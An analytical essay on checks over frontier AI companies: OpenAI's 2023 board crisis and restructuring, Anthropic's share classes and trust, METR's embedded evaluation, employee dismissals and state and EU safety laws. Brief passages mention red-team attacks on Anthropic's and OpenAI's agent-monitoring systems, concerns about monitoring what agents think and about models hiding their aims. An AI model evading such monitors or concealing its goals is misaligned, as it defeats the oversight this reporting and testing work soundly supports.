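- Willingness: they will use their power even when it makes them unpopular.
- Survival: the body keeps its members and its powers after it has acted.

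Directors need authority, timely information and secure seats, and a weakness in one can cancel the rest. Directors who can fire a chief executive will act too late if they only hear about a model on launch day, and directors who lose their seats after winning one dispute can't intervene in the next.

### OpenAI's board fires Sam Altman

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a profit-making company in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled that company, and its duty was to OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. On paper, the board had unusual legal power and independence. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023, but neither it nor any other investor had a vote on the board. Three of the six directors were outsiders who owned no shares in the company.

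On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, describes an unprecedented employee revolt and huge pressure from investors. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

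The directors had the legal right to refuse. But if the staff had left, the directors would have controlled a company without employees, and those employees would have built the same models at Microsoft, whose board had no duty to OpenAI's mission. The employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion and the crisis put that sale in doubt.

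The board may have lacked information too. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said the board learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman repeatedly gave directors inaccurate information about safety processes.

A law firm that reviewed Altman's firing for the new board concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, and that his conduct didn't require his removal. Although the directors weren't trying to stop a dangerous model, the case is still the best available evidence on whether a board can survive using its strongest power, because this one lost most of its members within a week. The directors made this more likely by giving staff and investors no warning and little explanation. A better-prepared board might have kept more of the staff on its side.

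### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI's nonprofit held its assets for charitable purposes, so the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is registered, and California, where it is based, could challenge a change in its structure. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with both offices, and completed a revised restructuring on 28 October.

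The profit-making arm became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of it and Microsoft about 27%, while employees and other investors held the rest. In return for not objecting, the attorneys general obtained several conditions:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' profits.
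- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order extra safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, stays off the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, had to be people who don't sit on the company's board.
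- OpenAI has to tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

These conditions address two weaknesses of the 2023 board. Kolter has a right to information, and a state official outside the company can object if someone tries to strip the committee of its powers.

They do less to make the Foundation independent of the company. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, including Altman. If the Foundation's directors voted on whether to dismiss the company's directors for ignoring a danger, most of them would be voting on their own dismissal. The Foundation's stake in OpenAI, worth about $130 billion at the time, also funds its charitable work, so it has a financial reason to want OpenAI to grow.

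It is hard to tell how willing the committee is to use its powers. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, but executives can order a pause without the committee, so the pauses don't show whether the committee demanded them. The committee could have stopped OpenAI from launching Astra in September, but didn't. It may have examined the model closely and found the safeguards good enough, or it may have deferred to management. Outsiders would need to see the committee's decisions and reasons to know which.

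No condition can make employees stay. If the committee blocked a model and most of the staff threatened to leave, the committee would be in much the same position as the directors were in 2023.

### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The public can now own part of the company but has little control over it. In its prospectus, Anthropic divides its stock into five classes.

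| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, one vote per share |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

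Only Class A and Class N shares carry a right to Anthropic's profits. If the company issues more Class A shares, the weight of the founders' share rises automatically to stay at 50.1%.

Dario Amodei needs other founders' support to direct the founders' share. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, and a majority normally decides, so he and his sister Daniela need two of the other five. Some decisions require more than a majority. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a report on the final prospectus, adds that the founders' share generally follows the votes of the Class A shareholders if the founders can't reach a majority. If one founder left and the others split three to three, the other shareholders could therefore decide the matter.

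Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors have to balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. Delaware law doesn't specify how much weight each should get, and courts accept almost any informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. In a listed company, they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the sale price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, so many investors could sue. Being harmed by an unsafe model doesn't give a person the right to sue under this duty. The duty therefore gives directors who want to delay a model a good defence against angry investors, but does very little to make reluctant directors delay one. OpenAI's directors face a stricter rule on paper,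 because they are supposed to consider only the mission on safety questions.

### When the trustees want a delay and the founders don't

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model, and all five trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust want three more months of testing, but all seven founders want to release it on Monday.

Management runs the company from day to day, so the release will go ahead unless somebody stops it. The trustees can object, because they advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. They can also request an outside review under the Responsible Scaling Policy, but neither step stops the release. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trustees can't dismiss Amodei either, because the prospectus gives them power only over who sits on the board.

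So they need the board, which has seven seats. The trust elects four of the directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Under the prospectus, the founders' 50.1% lets them choose the other three. If all four of the trust's directors vote for a delay, it passes even if the other three oppose it. The board can then order management to hold the model back and replace a chief executive who refuses.

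Each of those four directors has to judge what is right for the company rather than act as the trust's delegate, and might agree with the founders. The trust could replace a director who did, but by then customers might already be using the model.

The count also depends on every seat being full. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post (loops, 2026), as of 7 October 2026, before the listing, the trust had filled only three of its four seats, with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. At the time, Amodei, as chief executive, had the deciding vote in a tie. If the fourth seat were still empty and that rule still applied, the board would split three to three and Amodei would settle the dispute in his own favour.

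The trust may not fully control the fourth seat even when it is filled. In the prospectus, Anthropic wrote that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove these directors, and thezvi calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the rest. If the trust can't choose that director freely, it has three dependable votes against the founders' three, and one person could decide whether the company waits.

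If the trust wins the board vote, the founders can't use their 50.1% to remove its directors, because their share doesn't count in those elections. They also can't call a shareholder vote to release the model, because Delaware law leaves business decisions to the board. To release it, they would have to overrule the trust itself.

### Who can overrule the trust

Accounts differ on whether shareholders can override the trust, partly because they describe different dates. When loops examined Anthropic's charter in early October, it contained no provision for shareholders to override the trust. Shareholders could convert the trust's share into an ordinary one only with the trust's consent. loops presumed that the trust agreement, which isn't public, let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. That would fit Anthropic's 2023 description of a "failsafe" that let a large enough supermajority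 of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' agreement.

The later prospectus introduced the special shares for founders and employees. On thezvi's reading, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. The founders' general voting majority isn't enough by itself, so the employees may decide the outcome of a serious dispute, much as they did at OpenAI.

The employees' votes probably come from their Class E shares. thezvi reports that these votes depend almost entirely on how many shares each employee has pledged to charity. If so, early employees who promised to give away most of their wealth would have much more say than an engineer who has pledged nothing. These early employees may care more about the mission than the average employee does, but they may also have known the founders for years and be reluctant to side against them with trustees they have hardly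 met.

A fight with the trust could also cost the staff money. For up to 180 days after the listing, employees can sell only part of their holdings. If a boardroom crisis drove down the share price in that time, they would be unable to sell most of their shares. OpenAI's staff faced a similar threat in 2023, when the board's decision endangered their share sale.

The founders could threaten to resign, but resigning would eventually weaken their legal position. If fewer than three of them remain in the founders' company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition period begins, after which Anthropic cancels their special share without paying for it. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the employees' special shares end at the same time. If five founders left together and did not return, then some 18 months later the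 trust would still be electing most of the board and the founders' 50.1% would be gone. That process is much slower than a model's release, which takes a day, or the loss of a company's best researchers, which can happen in a week.

### Would the trustees use their power?

Anthropic's trustees look more independent than OpenAI's Foundation. When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined them in July, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the trustees hold no equity in the company and are separate from its management and investors. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so the founders can't refuse to reappoint a troublesome trustee.

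Anthropic's trustees may also be better informed than OpenAI's directors were in 2023, since some of Anthropic's Risk Reports need the trustees' approval. But they have other careers, and they depend heavily on Anthropic's employees to tell them what the models can do.

Besides Bernanke, the trustees include Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good corporate governance body but not an AI safety body. This worry is fair if a dispute is about whether a model is hiding its aims, which few economists or physicists have studied. It matters less if the trustees can get good advice, since the harder part may be standing up to seven confident founders. Bernanke at least made decisions under severe pressure during the 2008 financial crisis.

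The trustees don't seem to have publicly opposed Anthropic's management so far. They had an opportunity in February 2026, when the company dropped its pause pledge, because the old policy required Anthropic to consult the trust about changes. They may have thought the new policy was better, as Karnofsky does, or objected in private. Nobody outside the company has seen the trust prevail in a disagreement with the founders.

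The listing makes that test more likely. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expects the listing to put increasing pressure on the company's governance. Public shareholders can't outvote the trust or the founders, but they can sell their shares, and a falling price hurts employees whose pay is mostly stock.

### Founder control at Meta, xAI and Google

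Founders also control several of Anthropic's rivals, and those companies have no trust like Anthropic's. Mark Zuckerberg has roughly 60% of the votes at Meta, although he owns less than 15% of the company. His votes elect the board, so neither the other shareholders nor the board can remove him against his will.

Investors sometimes want more safety than founders do, as Meta's experience shows. In August 2026, the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that Meta had for years resisted shareholder activists who tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings. Zuckerberg's votes protected the company from that pressure.

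Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. The company dropped that status the following year without a public announcement, which suggests that the status offers little protection when one person controls the company. xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose share sale in June 2026 concentrated power in Musk's hands. At Anthropic, changing this status would normally require both board approval and a shareholder vote, so the trust's directors could block it.

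Alphabet owns all of Google DeepMind, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never published the members' names. DeepMind's leaders later spent years negotiating for more legal independence, until Google ended the talks in 2021. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, can argue for a delay, but if Alphabet's chief executive and board disagree, he has no separate body to appeal to.

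Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also compares Anthropic with the New York Times, whose controlling family elects about 70% of the board through a trust. Public shareholders elect the rest. This arrangement has lasted for decades, which is some evidence that a listed company can keep a mission and still attract investors. But the family owns part of the newspaper and has a name to protect. Anthropic's trustees have neither incentive, which makes them less likely to act out of greed but perhaps also less willing to fight for the mission.

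### Protection from investors or dependence on seven people

Founder control could protect Anthropic's long-term research from investors who want faster returns, but it also concentrates authority in a small group (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The founders' 50.1% of the votes keeps them in place if they want to delay a model and investors don't, but it also protects them from objections from anyone except the trust if they want to release a model too early.

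The founders have a lot of money at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists 241 to 245 million shares for each, including some stock options. At $83 a share, that is about $20 billion each. If a delay cut the share price by 10%, each founder would lose about $2 billion on paper. They have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, so their personal loss would be about $400 million each. But founders who plan to give billions away may also persuade themselves that a higher share price is good for the world.

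Seven founders judging a model's safety are safer than one, but perhaps not by much. If each had a 20% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, and their mistakes were independent, a majority would be wrong only about 3% of the time. If they all reasoned alike, the chance would still be 20%. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI together, have worked side by side since, hold almost equal stakes and include a brother and sister, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

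On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This goes further than the prospectus, which ties a slowdown to the rest of the industry. Public shareholders can't enforce the promise through their votes. If the founders changed their minds, only the trust would have the votes to hold them to it.

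OpenAI's experience supports Karnofsky's reduced confidence in such structures, since its board had almost all the legal power it needed and still lost. But his advice not to rely on them leaves outsiders relying on the founders' character, and he is married to one of the founders. The trust may also still be useful. Even if the founders could overrule it, they would have to win over the employees, and investors, journalists and regulators would probably notice. A founder who expects such a fight may agree to another month of testing to avoid it.

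The trust may already have had this effect in private, so its record is hard to judge. A public dispute would be better evidence, especially if the trustees delayed a model that the founders wanted to release and still had their seats and powers a year later.

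## Outside evaluators and employees as checks on company leaders

Anthropic's trustees depend on the company's staff to tell them about dangers. An outside evaluator could give them, and the public, a second account. To do this without relying on the leaders' goodwill, the evaluator needs access, freedom to publish, funding from outside the company and enough people.

Outside evaluators need full access, freedom to publish, independent funding and enough time, and they can easily have some of these without the others. If an evaluator sees everything but needs the company's permission to publish, the company can ignore its advice without the public knowing. An evaluator that is free to publish but depends on the company's fees has a reason to soften its findings so that the company renews its contract. Even an honest, well-funded team can't report on documents it doesn't have time to read.

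### METR's access before October 2026

METR, the nonprofit that first proposed frontier safety frameworks, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. It then seems to have had no special access to new models for some time, according to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch. Many people in AI safety assumed it was still checking them. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement in which METR described its early work as informal pilots and said it had no formal arrangements with companies.

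Companies later gave METR more access. METR's *Updates* page lists an exercise from March 2026 in which one employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In May, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, in which the company argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR published its view that the report did not adequately support that conclusion, which suggests that it wasn't only trying to please Anthropic.

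### Anthropic's terms for METR

Amodei promised embedded evaluators in his September essay. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started this work. CNA reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

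Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture (their internal design) stay off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can question a redaction in public as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers.

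| Tier | Access | Publication | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic has to approve the report | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. It needs Anthropic's permission to disclose anything alarming it finds. Anthropic told Reuters that it requires this of new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. A newcomer might misread a test, so it is fair for Anthropic to comment on a draft, but this is a weaker reason for a veto because Anthropic could publish a reply to any mistake. The company says it will consider giving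 SecureBio more freedom after this review.

METR's terms might have looked much worse ten days before the announcement. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had backed "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two unnamed people as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed.

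Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports. Reuters had also seen one of the contracts that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. More than 200 researchers had signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR got better terms than Anthropic had reportedly wanted, though it is unclear whether the letter, the press or METR's own bargaining changed the company's mind.

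### What METR found, and what Anthropic removed

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR also examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company gave METR data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to AI use, which is also a highly uncertain estimate. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

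Anthropic's system card for a small model, Haiku 5.5, had put the speedup at 1.7 times. METR's benchmark estimate was higher, at 1.9 times, because METR had access to newer models that Anthropic hadn't released and included them in the estimate.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning, though. According to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had the right to disclose this, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It conceded that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

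Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to build AI faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and an outsider can't tell how much of the missing text Anthropic would have removed for safety alone.

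McCandlish also said this work was separate from the embedded programme, so it doesn't show how the October terms work in practice. UA.News reports that the categories Anthropic can redact under those terms include customer data, privileged information and model architecture. Those three may not cover everything that could help a rival speed up. If METR's first embedded report has gaps as large as November's, the categories cover more than they appear to.

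METR's central estimate is very close to the doubling of pace that could cross the research threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and thought, based on the new assessment, that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", as Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

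Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on whether it has crossed the threshold. METR can only say that it seems to have. Anthropic makes that decision itself, and McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands relative to its policy.

Full publication wouldn't have settled the question either, because METR and Anthropic researchers both had significant doubts about how to interpret the redacted evidence. METR changed its view of possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment. In informal Slack polls, employees put their own productivity gain at about 12 times, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's speedup isn't the same as the company's. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting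 harder to measure. So even an evaluator with excellent access can be unable to tell whether a company has crossed a threshold.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research* page, though Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others have given it access and tokens (free use of their models). It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, enough that it can risk offending any one company.

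Outside evaluators can't do this work without access, and the companies decide who gets it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR is unusually open about this. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote that its need for good relations with companies affected how it designed the exercise. For example, it offered them a "silent exit option" and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions.

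The same pressure affected the investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had planned two days at OpenAI but spent six there over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. The Indian Express reports that they stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually provided. But they also said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after a serious incident, and that this worry influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

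Unlike a regulator with a right of entry, METR has to worry about whether companies will invite it back. Its candour about this helps readers allow for the problem but doesn't remove it.

Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, has a more ordinary conflict of interest. The two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the evaluation, and Anthropic will pay for it directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had publicly argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developer.

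Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should be independent and hold no equity in the company. Accenture's managers would have to weigh a damning report against a partnership that could bring in far more than the evaluation fee, though Accenture has many other clients and losing Anthropic might not hurt it much. Auditors of company accounts face the same conflict of interest, and after the Enron scandal the United States barred them from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

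METR's funding could also become less independent. Karnofsky warned that Anthropic's employees might become major donors to nonprofits like METR. If they do, an evaluator's funding could depend on Anthropic's share price even if it accepts no money from the company.

### Six people and the bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison weakens the company's case. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks get teams of inspectors with rotating staff and decades of established process, while METR's six people have to read a large volume of internal documents and also design their own tests.

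How much this matters depends on the kind of failing. Suppose the six can read a random 5% of the relevant records. If a bad habit shows up in 20 records, they have a 64% chance of seeing at least one of them. If a bad decision shows up in only one, they have a 5% chance of seeing it. With twelve people reading 10% of the records, those chances would rise to 88% for the habit but only 10% for the decision. A small team is therefore much better at detecting a careless culture than a single well-hidden lapse.

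A bigger weakness in the comparison with banks is that bank examiners have legal power. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and their agency can order the bank to change its conduct. Anthropic chose METR and gave it access voluntarily. If METR thinks a release is too dangerous, it can publish that view and hope the board, the trust or the government acts on it.

Bank examiners can also compare a bank's capital with a required minimum, while AI evaluators have no agreed standard for how much evidence of safety a frontier model needs.

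METR can publish its findings, which gives it one advantage over bank examiners, who keep most of theirs confidential. Publishing might have helped at Silicon Valley Bank, which had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors hadn't done enough to make the bank fix its problems. Depositors and investors might have acted sooner if they had seen the findings, though they might also have started the bank run earlier.

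### Have other developers followed?

Embedded evaluation is a good test of whether safety practices spread between companies, because Anthropic publicly promised it on a known date and rivals could copy it without waiting for an agreement. It is also useful even if only some developers adopt it, since the world learns something from each one that lets evaluators in.

| Company | Promise | Progress |
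|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators, 12 September 2026 | METR working inside by 15 October |
| OpenAI | To follow Anthropic in expanding evaluators' access, 12 September | Still finalising contracts on 9 October |
| Google, Meta, SpaceXAI | An outside auditor, under the White House accord of 29 September | Promised on 3 December to hire auditors by the end of the year |

OpenAI copied the promise within hours but took longer to put it into practice. Almost four weeks later, it said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors and would give details in the coming weeks, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Anthropic had a head start because it had been working with METR on reviews of its Risk Reports for a year.

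Google, Meta and SpaceXAI seem to have promised less. The accord doesn't specify how the outside reviews should work, so a company could hire an auditor who never enters its offices. But Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot early in 2026, months before Amodei's essay, which suggests they will accept some outside scrutiny, at least when they can withdraw.

Evaluators can also carry practices between companies. The results of METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring systems came out in March. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee published the results of a similar exercise inside OpenAI, which also found new vulnerabilities. Seven months is fairly quick for this industry, and neither company had to persuade the other to adopt the practice.

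In the autumn talks, the companies and evaluators discussed barring individual evaluators from working inside two developers at the same time, to protect trade secrets. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but the evaluators inside each company would have less to compare it with. It would also stretch a small profession further. If METR needed six people for each of five developers, it would need 30, and none could move to another company in an emergency.

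### What employees can see

Outside evaluators learn much more when someone tells them which records to read. Employees can tell them, because they know which tests their team skipped, which warnings a manager overruled and what the company plans to train next. Employees also greatly outnumber any evaluation team, and some understand the systems because they built them.

But employees who speak up can lose a lot of money. In 2024, the public learned that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. According to Lider's *Glavni ljudi napuštaju Altmanov Open AI zbog zabrinutosti za sigurnost*, anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, possibly worth millions of dollars, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance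 researcher, said he gave up equity so that he could criticise OpenAI later. Altman acknowledged the clause about cancelling equity and said the company was changing it.

That June, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter about weak oversight and the lack of protection for whistleblowers. They wrote that companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*). Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, so they do little for an engineer who thinks a legal release could cause a disaster.

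Company policies can fill some of that gap. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic let staff report possible breaches anonymously, promised to protect them from retaliation and ruled out non-disparagement agreements that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. In 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only company in the institute's Index to have published such a policy in full.

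A channel for reporting breaches is less useful when a company has fewer binding rules. When Anthropic turned its pause pledge and future safeguards into recommendations, it reduced the number of decisions employees could report as violations. For example, an employee who thinks a Risk Report is badly argued may have only their own judgement to cite.

Employees can resign and speak publicly. An Anthropic researcher did so after the Hugging Face attack, and the warnings caught lawmakers' attention, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). However, people who resign lose access to internal information, so what they know soon goes out of date.

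### OpenAI's three dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood.

Both men linked their dismissals to that contact. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", which he took as an accusation of leaking. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak said OpenAI told him, without details or anything in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he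 had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for raising concerns. It said an investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. The company told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it strongly agreed with the recommendations in their open letter, including continued work with outside researchers. OpenAI didn't publish its evidence because it generally keeps employment matters private. METR declined to comment.

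When a company dismisses a critic for leaking secrets, outsiders can't tell which of them is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak, and it would let fewer evaluators in if it couldn't. But a company could also use a vague rule about sensitive information to get rid of a critic. OpenAI has faced this suspicion before. In April 2024 it dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Both had worked on its Superalignment team.

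Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. METR's report on OpenAI's monitoring systems appeared two weeks later, on 22 October. This is mildly reassuring, though METR may have done the three weeks of work before the dismissals.

Regardless of who is right, an OpenAI engineer who sees the contact for an outside investigation lose his job, for reasons neither side has documented in public, may have good reason to tell the next evaluator as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce that fear by writing down what staff may share and by giving anyone it accuses a specific written reason. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team like colleagues gives its staff some protection if they speak openly. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR has also proposed that every developer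 let evaluators interview employees in private, so that a worried engineer could speak without a manager present.

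## From voluntary practice to law

A law giving outside evaluators access would make them less dependent on companies' goodwill, and it would also apply to developers that made no voluntary commitments. Legislators in California, New York and Europe have already made safety frameworks, once voluntary, compulsory. Other legislators are now doing the same with independent audits.

Karnofsky sketched this route years ago in *What AI companies can do today to help*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. He imagined that the leading companies would commit not to build systems they couldn't show to be safe, and that newer companies would feel "soft pressure" to do the same. Governments would eventually put similar principles into regulations and treaties. Regulation later became one of the goals of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

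In practice, a few companies adopt a measure, legislators see that it is feasible and require it by statute, and the remaining companies have to comply. A measure can become law this way because it is feasible, without anyone having shown that it reduces risk.

### Safety frameworks become compulsory

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, two years after Anthropic published the first safety framework. When it endorsed the bill, Anthropic wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. In Europe, the AI Act sets the duties and a Code of Practice describes one way to meet them.

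| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations (calculations) | Much the same companies | Makers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What they must do | Publish a framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | Assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents; companies that sign the Code also write a framework |
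| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

SB 53 allows a company to be fined for breaking its own framework, which no voluntary commitment did. But the company still writes the framework, and it can weaken the text if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge eight weeks after the law took effect, and the law did not require the company to keep the pledge.

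The American fines are also small relative to company revenue. Anthropic's revenue averaged $1 million about every twelve minutes in the first nine months of 2026. A European fine of 3% of revenue from those nine months alone would be roughly $1 billion, which is large enough to change a decision about a release.

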